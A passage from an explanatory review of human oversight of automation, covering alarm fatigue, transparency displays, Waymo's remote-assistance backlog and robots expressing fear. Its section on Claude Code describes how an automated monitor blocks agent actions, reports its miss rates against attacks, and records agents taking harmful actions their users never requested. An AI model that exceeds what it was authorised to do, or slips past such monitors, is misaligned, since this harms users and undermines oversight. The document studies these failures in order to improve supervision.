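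Gerber and colleagues suggest that the bars were only advice, which people had to weigh against carrying on with the film. The car in their study never asked anyone to take over, so red bars had no consequences. The drivers shown the heartbeat display did look up more in thick fog, but they had practised for 30 to 40 minutes beforehand, including several emergency manoeuvres.

People who had experienced the interruptions kept glancing at the road during calm stretches, even after the picture came back. They did not rate the system as less usable or remember significantly less of the films. However, they were no better at spotting test signs the researchers had added to the roadside, so the extra glances did not clearly make them more aware of their surroundings.

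The timing of an interruption also matters. In half of the announced takeovers in Gaspar and colleagues' experiment, the trivia tablet went black 0.3 seconds before the request. Drivers looked up sooner but took control later than when the tablet stayed on. A last-moment interruption makes drivers look up but gives them no extra time to work out what is happening.

Vibration can also show people what the machine is unsure about. In *Feeling Uncertain* (2020), 14 people drove a simulated car themselves while wearing a belt with 16 small motors. A vibration on one side of the waist meant a vehicle was approaching from that direction, and it grew stronger as the time to collision shrank. When the car detected something ahead but couldn't determine which lane it was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions. Drivers understood this and used it when fog limited their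 view. They were already in control, so the experiment provides little evidence about takeovers. Still, a signal that something is ahead in one of two lanes is much more useful than one that shows only a general level of doubt.

### What should the machine show?

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out an influential model of what a supervisor needs to know. They worked mainly on military robots and other automated agents for the US Army Research Laboratory. Their model adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive the things around them, understand what they mean together, and predict what will happen next. Chen and colleagues ask what a machine would have to display to give its supervisor the same kinds of knowledge about the machine:

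| Level | What the machine shows | Example for a car in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and planned actions | "Staying in this lane at 50 mph" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it is working within | "Slower because fog is blocking the laser sensor" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, including the chance of failure and its uncertainty | "May lose the lane markings within a minute" |

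The heartbeat conveys only part of Level 3. It signals to the driver that trouble is more likely, but not what kind of trouble or why. Other information is sometimes more useful to show than uncertainty. For example, a message about how far the autopilot was turning the control wheel might have helped the captain of China Airlines Flight 006. That information belongs to Level 1 and requires no estimate of the chance of failure. Chen and colleagues do not think a supervisor always needs all three levels. Someone in a hurry may need only the planned action and its likely result.

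The aim is for people to accept the machine's correct decisions and override its wrong ones. Chen and colleagues therefore do not expect transparency to increase trust in general, since a good display should make people trust an unreliable machine less. They expect more information to mean more work for the person reading it, although simple graphics and ready-made predictions could offset some of this.

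### Does transparency improve performance?

The evidence is mixed. In a later summary, Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that people consistently performed better in their simulations as the agents became more transparent. Reviews of the wider literature, including *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), also link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a higher workload. But in a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because "transparency" covers many different displays and tasks, and the average may hide some displays that work well.

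Most of this research also differs from driving because a person typically has some time to accept or reject the machine's recommendation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide whether an automated system had picked the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Greater transparency made their decisions more accurate but did not make up for the harm done by the shorter deadline. A driver with seven seconds has even less time to read an explanation, so the explanation has to come before the emergency.

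People may also use transparency to save effort. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change workload, but people checked the automation's advice less. The paper describes this as a benefit, which it is if the advice is usually right, but less checking is a problem when a persuasive explanation accompanies wrong advice.

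Only some of these experiments separate uncertainty from other kinds of information. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) did, and their result is discouraging for a fear-like gauge. Greater transparency made people more accurate, sped up their correct decisions and lowered their workload, but showing the automation's confidence had no net effect. When the displayed confidence was low, people rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and they took longer to decide. The display made them more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. Caution may still be useful in a car, where missing a hazard can be fatal and an unnecessary glance at the road does little harm.

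A US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026; report dated November 2025), found that transparency could make matters worse. In the study, 24 Army aviators did several tasks at once on a computer. An automated system estimated their workload and, when they seemed to be struggling, either took over a task by itself or left that choice to the aviator. In some sessions, the system displayed what it was doing and why.

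The transparent display raised the aviators' workload and made them less efficient at multitasking. With the opaque display, they also better understood the situation and what would happen next. Having a choice about the handover improved their awareness and helped them rely on the automation appropriately. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations available on demand or at particular stages of a flight.

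This finding is a warning about crowded screens more than about fear-like signals, because the display showed the system's state and reasons, not its uncertainty, and control passed from a busy human to a machine. A driver watching a film has the opposite problem, with too little to do until the car suddenly needs help. But an AI agent that explains every step to a supervisor busy with other work could easily have the effect Vogl and colleagues found.

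### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include decisions about hiring, credit and access to public services. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override it or stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of the human tendency to rely too much on automation.

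The article does not require a running display of uncertainty. A developer might use one to help people monitor a system, but the experiments suggest that adding one would not by itself show that oversight is effective. Developers would have to test whether supervisors notice the display and make better decisions.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the date that applies to a developer depends on the outcome of that proposal. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

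### From a 20-minute drive to months of use

Drivers in a simulator know that researchers are watching them, and have usually just learned what the display means. Kunze and colleagues included only one failure in their drive to make it more realistic, but acknowledge that even one in 20 minutes is more than a real driver would encounter. They also doubt that people would keep checking a visual gauge over a long period, especially if the car was driving safely.

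How people behave when they feel at home in an automated car supports this doubt. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour During Highly-Automated Driving* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2017), six experienced drivers made a simulated commute on five consecutive weekdays and were invited to bring whatever they liked. They quickly became engrossed in their own activities. Some moved or reclined their seats, and they typically propped their belongings on the steering wheel, where a book or laptop could easily hide a gauge in the instrument cluster. Their trust in the car was high throughout. *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (Large, Burnett and colleagues), a larger five-day experiment with 49 drivers, also found high trust from the outset. A display meant to make people more careful therefore has to work against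 a strong initial tendency to relax.

People may even become more comfortable with a machine after repeatedly seeing its uncertainty. Jansen and colleagues showed 50 people videos of real drives twice a day for three days. Coloured overlays marked the pedestrians and vehicles that the software had detected, and icons showed whether it expected each pedestrian to cross. Participants had mixed reactions to the software's visible mistakes, but their trust and perceived safety still rose over the three days. The simulated car was supposed to handle all the driving, and nobody had to take over, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

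Five days is still much shorter than months of commuting, in which failures would be rare. Suppose a car's pulse reaches 140 on 50 foggy mornings a year, and the car needs help on one of them. If the display is well calibrated, a pulse of 140 means a risk of only 2%. That may be many times the risk on a clear day, and enough reason to look at the road. But the driver will also have seen the pulse reach 140 on 49 mornings when nothing happened.

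## When do people stop responding to warnings?

When a danger is rare, as with the car that needs help on only one foggy morning in 50, most warnings will be false even if the detector is good. People who keep checking and finding nothing tend to respond more slowly or stop responding.

### Why most warnings are false

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. A warning signal catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly goes off on 5% of the safe ones. The supervisor gets 45 true warnings and about 498 false ones, so only 8% of the warnings are real. In general:

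share of warnings that are real = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of actions that are dangerous, h is the share of dangerous actions that the signal catches, and f is the share of safe actions that set it off. Some variations on the example show which of these matters most:

| Signal | True warnings | False warnings | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, goes off on 5% of safe actions | 45 | 498 | 8% |
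| Catches 99% instead | about 50 | 498 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, goes off on 0.5% of safe actions | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| The same, but only 5 actions are dangerous | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |

Even a detector that catches nearly every dangerous action gives mostly false warnings, because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1. Cutting the false warnings to a tenth makes almost half of all warnings real. If the agent then becomes ten times safer and the detector stays the same, the share of real warnings falls back to 8%, so a safer agent needs a more selective detector.

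Warnings that are false 92% of the time still carry information. A warning raises the chance of danger from 0.5% to 8%, and silence lowers it to about 0.05%. But the supervisor has to check about 12 warnings to find a real one, and would usually be right to assume the next one is false.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Patient monitors in intensive care raise frequent alarms, many of them false. An alarm starts when a heart rhythm looks abnormal or a measurement such as blood pressure leaves its permitted range. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.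 Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false.

Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, 93% came from episodes too short to need treatment. The hospital had also added to the noise by choosing to make several alarms beep that the manufacturer supplied as silent messages, including those for atrial fibrillation and breathing rate. Ordinary activities caused some of the noise too, since a patient brushing their teeth can set off the alarm for a stopped heart. The systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) cites a similar range for intensive care, with 85–99% of alarms false or clinically insignificant.

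Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They do describe a patient's death that made the news in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Government investigators partly blamed alarm fatigue.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, measured the response itself. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, and doctors reviewed the recordings to decide which alarms had called for any action. In intensive care 12.9% of the clinical alarms did, and on an ordinary ward 1.0%. The researchers then took the potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and compared the time until the nurse came with the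 number of unimportant alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

| Unimportant alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

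In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 unimportant alarms as after a few. The pattern was less clear on the ward, where nurses answered half of the alarms about as fast as before, but the slowest quarter went unanswered for nearly an hour. This could be fatigue or triage, with nurses going at once to the alarms they thought mattered and leaving the rest. The bottom row is also based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The sickest patients probably cause both the most alarms and the most work, and the study was too small to separate the effects of the two.

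A larger follow-up supports triage as part of the explanation. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) used 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms required action, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That is 0.4%, about a twentieth of the share in the AI agent example. The typical response to an alarm took more than ten minutes. But *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports an average of under one minute for the alarms that mattered, and concludes that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms those would be.

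The nurses had other information to go on, since a nurse knows which child is getting worse and can often guess that a particular alarm means a loose sensor. Even so, the same study found that responses became a little slower with every hour of the shift, and that nurses in their first year responded faster than experienced ones. Perhaps the newer nurses had not yet learned how rarely the alarms mattered.

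### False alarms and misses

Psychologists call the decline in response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Alarm fatigue is a little broader, since true but trivial warnings can also cause it. Bonafide and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore unreliable alarms or to answer them more slowly. One pattern in this research, called probability matching, is that people answer roughly the share of alarms they expect to be real. This is a poor compromise, because a supervisor who answered a random 8% of the AI agent's warnings would make about 45 checks and stop about four of the 50 dangerous actions.

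Raising the threshold for warnings reduces false alarms but increases misses. In theory, false alarms should weaken compliance, the habit of responding to warnings, because a given warning is less likely to be real. Misses should weaken reliance, which is the habit of assuming all is well when there is no warning, because silence becomes a weaker sign of safety.

Experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, suggest that false alarms are worse than misses. Misses reduced mainly reliance, which is people's trust that silence means nothing is wrong. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, which is people's response to warnings. People who had heard many false alarms responded less to the warnings and spent more effort checking the machine when it had reported nothing. One likely reason is that false alarms are harder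 to overlook than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* also lists how obvious an error is among the factors that can change how much people depend on automation.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared false alerts with misses in a drone simulator. Pilots flew a mission and searched the ground while an automatic monitor checked the aircraft's condition. One group had a perfect monitor and another had none. The other two groups had monitors that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. Eye-tracking results were consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance.

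This does not mean that designers should always prefer misses. A miss can kill someone, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check and some loss of trust. The experiments measured how people behaved with the automation, not how much harm each error would do outside a laboratory.

Evidence from real air traffic control gives good reason to think that false alarms do not always make people less responsive to warnings. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks surrounding 497 alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts more often or respond to them later, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. In many cases, the controllers had acted before the alert sounded.

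About half of those alerts were real, a far higher share than in a hospital. The controllers were also watching the aircraft on radar, so the alerts mostly confirmed or corrected what they already thought was happening. Less accurate alerts do cause problems for controllers. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined a set of alerts, practically all of which (313) experts judged to be false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% reported a higher workload and 38% reported being less aware of the situation.

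Nurses and controllers have information about the situation besides the alarm itself. The supervisor of an AI agent often has only the agent's request and whatever explanation comes with it, and so is less able to pick out the one warning that matters.

### Clicking "approve"

The largest test of such a supervisor concerns Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

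Careful reviewers could also produce the 97% figure. If 50 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. The contrast with plans is more informative, but it may not reflect carelessness either. Plans come up less often, and users usually have opinions about them, whereas a permission prompt may concern an obscure command in the middle of a long job. People may also reject a plan because they want something else. The comparison suggests that the same people can object to what an agent proposes when they have a reason to read it.

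Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice danger. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

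The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. Neither stopped 110 of the commands. Adding the testers' decisions to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

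The testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. This decline looks like alarm fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, since even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Many of them may have treated the prompts as a formality from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

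Anthropic was also testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that stops less often can do more work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer guarding a real database would probably do better than 13.6%. The comparison leaves out unnecessary blocks, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, despite being useless in practice. Still, the artificial setting alone can't easily explain a gap of 800 to 6, especially as the testers knew they were being evaluated.

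Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

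Users have also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Clinicians similarly disable alarms that bother them. In both cases, people miss the warnings they have turned off, even accurate ones.

### Hundreds of requests at once

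Supervisors can also fail to respond because too many machines ask for help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in these requests caused a backlog.

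According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests began to rise far above their usual volume. Cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

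SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the stalled taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge also slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach Waymo.

A backlog like this can build up quickly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose that 70 agents look after 800 cars and need one minute per request. If each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, the agents keep up, and about 38 cars are stopped at any moment. If each car drives for only five minutes, the agents can release 70 cars a minute, which keeps 350 moving and leaves 450 stopped, each for more than six minutes. The real figures for that evening were certainly different, but any fixed team can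 seem large enough until requests exceed what it can handle, and then waiting times rise steeply.

This can happen without anyone ignoring or disbelieving a warning. It was reasonable for a single car at a dark intersection to request confirmation, but one cause led hundreds of cars to do so at once. Waymo had designed these requests early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to a commentary published by Stanford's centre for internet and society (CIS), some of the taxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate problem.

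Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. A single warning of a district-wide power outage is much more useful to a supervisor than hundreds of requests from cars at its intersections. It also leaves staff free to help a car with a different problem, such as one blocking an ambulance.

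### Fewer warnings, and clearer ones

Engineers in refineries and power stations have dealt with overloaded operators for decades. Their main American standard for alarm management, ISA-18.2, reserves "alarm" for an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Under the standard, about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is a flood. At the acceptable rate, an operator handles 48 alarms in an eight-hour shift, so the 543 warnings in the first example would take more than 11 shifts, and the 95 from the more selective signal would take about two.

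A limit of this kind works best as a target for designers, because it gives them a reason to remove warnings that need no response and combine those with a common cause. A machine that simply went silent after its sixth warning in an hour might suppress the only real one. The limit doesn't transfer exactly from control rooms to other settings, because a driver needs far fewer alarms than one every ten minutes, and glancing at a simple command takes much less time than fixing a boiler. But a busy coding agent's permission prompts can number hundreds a day, far more than a control-room engineer would accept.

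Graded alarms keep the doubtful warnings but separate them from the likely ones. Take the 543 warnings again, and suppose the machine can sort them by its own estimate of danger:

| Level | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: "danger likely" | 35 | 50 | 41% |
| Amber: "danger possible" | 10 | 448 | 2% |

The supervisor can stop everything for a red warning and look at the amber ones when there is time. This works only if the estimates are calibrated and separate the dangerous cases from the safe ones. If people learn to ignore amber warnings altogether, they will still miss the ten real dangers among them.

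Hospital alarms show both the benefit and the risk of graded warnings, although their levels reflect how serious the problem would be and not how likely it is. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. About 85% were technical, such as those for a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and the less severe ones after 132 seconds. The median for less severe alarms rose by a second for every 5 extra alarms an hour, while the median for severe alarms rose by a second for every 128.

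Part of this difference comes from the rules. Staff have to silence a severe alarm by hand at the bedside, while a milder one stops by itself if the patient's readings return to normal. The study also could not separate true alarms from false ones. Even so, it is encouraging that staff still responded quickly to severe alarms when departments at the two busier hospitals averaged one alarm every 30 seconds. One nurse compared the place to the story of the boy who cried wolf, but several staff believed their colleagues still reacted quickly to the most serious alarms.

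Another remedy is to send routine warnings to a machine reviewer and only unusual ones to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated check in an earlier version of auto mode. A fast filter checked each action that could do real damage and leaned towards blocking. If the filter flagged an action, the same model reasoned about it more carefully and made the final decision. The reviewer was given the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not influence the decision.

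The first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 50 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, about 5% of blocks would be justified after the first stage and about 51% after the second, but about five more dangerous actions would get through. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from just 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

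A blocked agent usually looks for a safer method, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it must go back to the human. The user therefore gets few requests, and those few mean that something unusual is happening. This is a sensible use of limited attention. The reviewer is still a fallible model that attackers can study. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes important changes to live systems.

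### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Fewer interruptions may bring back the problem that Bainbridge described, in which people lose the skill they need for rare cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents makes this worse, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to judge the safety of each step while getting a job done, and the agent's plans, commands and results arrive faster than anyone can read them. Over months, people who hand their work to an agent also get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging whether the agent has done it well.

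They add that training could reinforce the decline without anyone intending it. Developers often treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training on those approvals will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review less likely.

The short-term part of the argument is well supported, including by Anthropic's finding that testers missed more of the dangerous commands as the prompts added up. The long-term part is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, a task quite different from supervising an agent. They present the training loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

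Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents differs from learning what to expect from search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it is as much a reason to ask people for fewer approvals as to train them to cope with many. They propose both. They would let an agent finish a logical unit of work and show the changes together, and use automatic checks for anything that needs no human judgement. They would also have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and regularly do the underlying work without AI.

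Their most testable proposal is to plant known errors, which they call canaries, in the agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a very large canary test. Planted errors also raise the share of warnings that deserve a stop. If 50 of them joined the 543 warnings in the first example, that share would rise from 8% to 16%, and the supervisor would have more reason to read each warning. But canaries take up time, stop working if people learn to recognise them, and are a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use monitoring data to judge workers' performance. They would rather have a missed canary lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

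## Does an emotional display work better than a plain warning?

Someone who approves text warnings without reading them might still react to a frightened voice. Roboticists have tested this by adding signs of fear to a machine's warnings. In two small experiments, people then moved sooner or completed a task more often. But the warning was correct in both experiments, so neither could show whether people can tell justified fear from a false alarm.

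### A robot that crouches

Moshkina (2012), in *Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect*, had people play inspectors at a mock disaster site in a Georgia Tech laboratory. Their guide was Nao, a 58 cm humanoid robot whose face cannot move. Partway through the two- to three-minute tour, the overhead lights went out. The robot said "Something is wrong" and pointed at the site of a supposed explosion. It then said that the structure was unsound and that "we need to evacuate immediately", and ended with "Please proceed to the exit."

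Every participant heard the same words. In one group the robot kept its normal manner throughout. In a second group it showed signs of nervousness after the lights went out by lowering its head, looking from side to side, clenching and unclenching its hands, and speaking faster and at a higher pitch. In a third group it did all this and also crouched after pointing, with one hand in front of its face.

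| | Calm | Nervous | Nervous and afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at "we need to evacuate immediately" | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 13 |
| Average time from "Please proceed to the exit" to a mark on the floor | 6.7 s | 5.4 s | 4.0 s |
| Participants' own nervousness afterwards (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The most interesting result is that 8 of the 27 people in the two expressive groups moved at the first hint, compared with none of the 14 in the calm group. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Most of the eight took a few steps, stopped and asked the robot what to do next. That is a good response for a supervisor because it starts a conversation before the emergency is fully under way.

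The walking times are weaker evidence. *An Integrative Framework of Time-Varying Affective Robotic Behavior* (Moshkina, 2011), a doctoral thesis with fuller results, gives times for only 34 people. The three groups did not differ significantly overall, although the calm group was significantly slower than the two expressive groups combined. Part of that difference may also be the same early start counted twice, since people who had taken a few steps at the first hint had a shorter distance left to walk when timing began.

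People did not seem to recognise what the robot was expressing. The group that saw it crouch rated its fear at 2.9 on a five-point scale, while the calm group rated it at 2.4, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet in an earlier online survey of 26 people, 81% had picked fear after watching a video of the crouch. Moshkina suggests that people in the laboratory had too much else to attend to, including the debris and what the robot was saying. A display may therefore hurry people without their knowing why. This is useful when people must act within seconds, but a supervisor who hasn't noticed the display can't question it.

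Like the tests of the heartbeat display, the experiment did not compare the emotional display with an equivalent plain warning. The nervous robot did better than a calm one, but a siren might have worked just as well, because a higher, faster voice is more urgent whether or not it sounds afraid, and a sudden crouch is hard to overlook.

### A frightened voice and a low battery

Scheutz, Schermerhorn and Kramer (2006), in *The Utility of Affect Expression in Natural Language Interactions*, tested expressions of fear in a joint task for a person and a robot. Twenty-four male computer science and engineering students used spoken commands to steer a robot around a room representing another planet. They had three minutes to find a spot where the robot's signal was strong enough to reach a spacecraft. After one minute the robot announced that its battery was low and they had to hurry, and after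 two minutes it said that one minute remained.

For some participants the robot's voice stayed neutral. For others it sounded frightened from the first battery warning, and more so from the second, with a higher pitch, faster speech and a quiver. In a third group the voice changed only when software detected stress in the participant's own voice. In the second group, the fear came from a quantity that the robot also used to choose between its goals:

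urgency = (time allowed − time remaining) ÷ time allowed

With one of three minutes left, urgency is 0.67. This roughly follows Norman's rule that a robot's expression should come directly from its internal processing.

Average completion times did not differ significantly between the three groups. But when Scheutz and colleagues pooled the two groups with emotional voices, the combined group was significantly faster than the neutral group. Success rates also differed significantly between the three groups. The paper does not include the groups' average times or success rates, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

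Participants were also not assigned to groups fully at random. Some in the stress-detection group never heard the frightened voice, so the researchers moved them to the neutral group and recruited three more people. Some of the people they moved had finished within the first minute, which should have made the neutral group look better and the benefit of fear look smaller. But with 24 people, a few reassignments can change a result considerably.

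The frightened voice may have worked by reminding participants that time was short. In the neutral group the robot mentioned its battery twice, while in the group where fear followed urgency, the voice stayed frightened for every later message, including routine signal readings. A spoken countdown might have worked just as well. Participants' reported stress rose by a similar amount in all three groups after the first battery warning, so the voice does not seem to have helped by alarming people more.

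### Lights on a machine without a face

Rescue sites are noisy and most rescue robots have no face or arms to express anything with. Akgun, Ghafurian and colleagues (2022), in *Using Affect as a Communication Modality to Improve Human-Robot Communication*, ran three online studies to find out whether such robots could use emotion as an extra channel. In the first, 78 people read messages that a rescue robot might send and chose the emotions or moods that suited each one. Fear was a strong match for some kinds of trouble but not for others:

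| Message | Best match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material detected | Fear | None |
| Risk of further collapse | Fear | None |
| Lost contact with the team outside | Fear | Annoyance |
| Behind schedule and getting dark | Annoyance | Fear |
| Battery running low | Tiredness | Fear |
| Stuck and might need help | Annoyance | None |

People mostly associated fear with threats from outside the robot. They thought a stuck robot should seem annoyed, although that is when a robot most plainly needs human help. This complicates the use of a fear-like signal, because supervisors often need to know about problems with the machine itself. By the same standard, the robot in Scheutz and colleagues' experiment should have sounded tired when its battery ran down.

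The match with fear also depends on how researchers ask the question. In the second study, 133 people rated each message on how good, powerful and active it seemed, and the researchers looked for the emotion word with the closest ratings in an existing dictionary. The messages about dangerous material and the risk of collapse, which were the two clearest cases of fear in the first study, were closest to disgust in the second, and fear ranked third.

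For the third study, Akgun and colleagues put strips of coloured lights on a Husky, a wheeled field robot. They based the light patterns on the same kind of ratings, with green for good, red for bad, brighter light for more powerful, and faster changes for more active. People rate fear as a weak and rather inactive emotion, so the robot showed fear as a dim red light that changed slowly, dimmer and slower than its light for annoyance. A designer who wanted to attract attention would probably choose a bright light that changed quickly.

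The 102 participants first learned the light signals from videos. They then watched the robot move around a simulated disaster area and guessed which of ten messages it was sending, while its text arrived too garbled for most of them to read. Those who saw the lights were about nine percentage points more accurate than those who did not, but no faster. After the training, 41 participants still had not learned all five signals. When these people misread the fear light, they usually took it for tiredness or annoyance.

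Participants who failed the training could still tell good news from bad by the colour. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the difference between red and green, with no emotion involved. The comparison group had no lights, so the study supports adding a second channel in case text fails, but it gives little reason to make that channel emotional.

### Showing doubt without fear

A robot's gesture can warn of poor performance without imitating fear. *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, by van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, describes two experiments in which some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance, while for others the gestures predicted nothing. People rated the robot with predictive gestures as more trustworthy, understandable and reliable, and those who learned the connection also acted to prevent the failure.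 This is closer to what a supervisor needs than a general increase in obedience, because people responded to information about the robot's performance.

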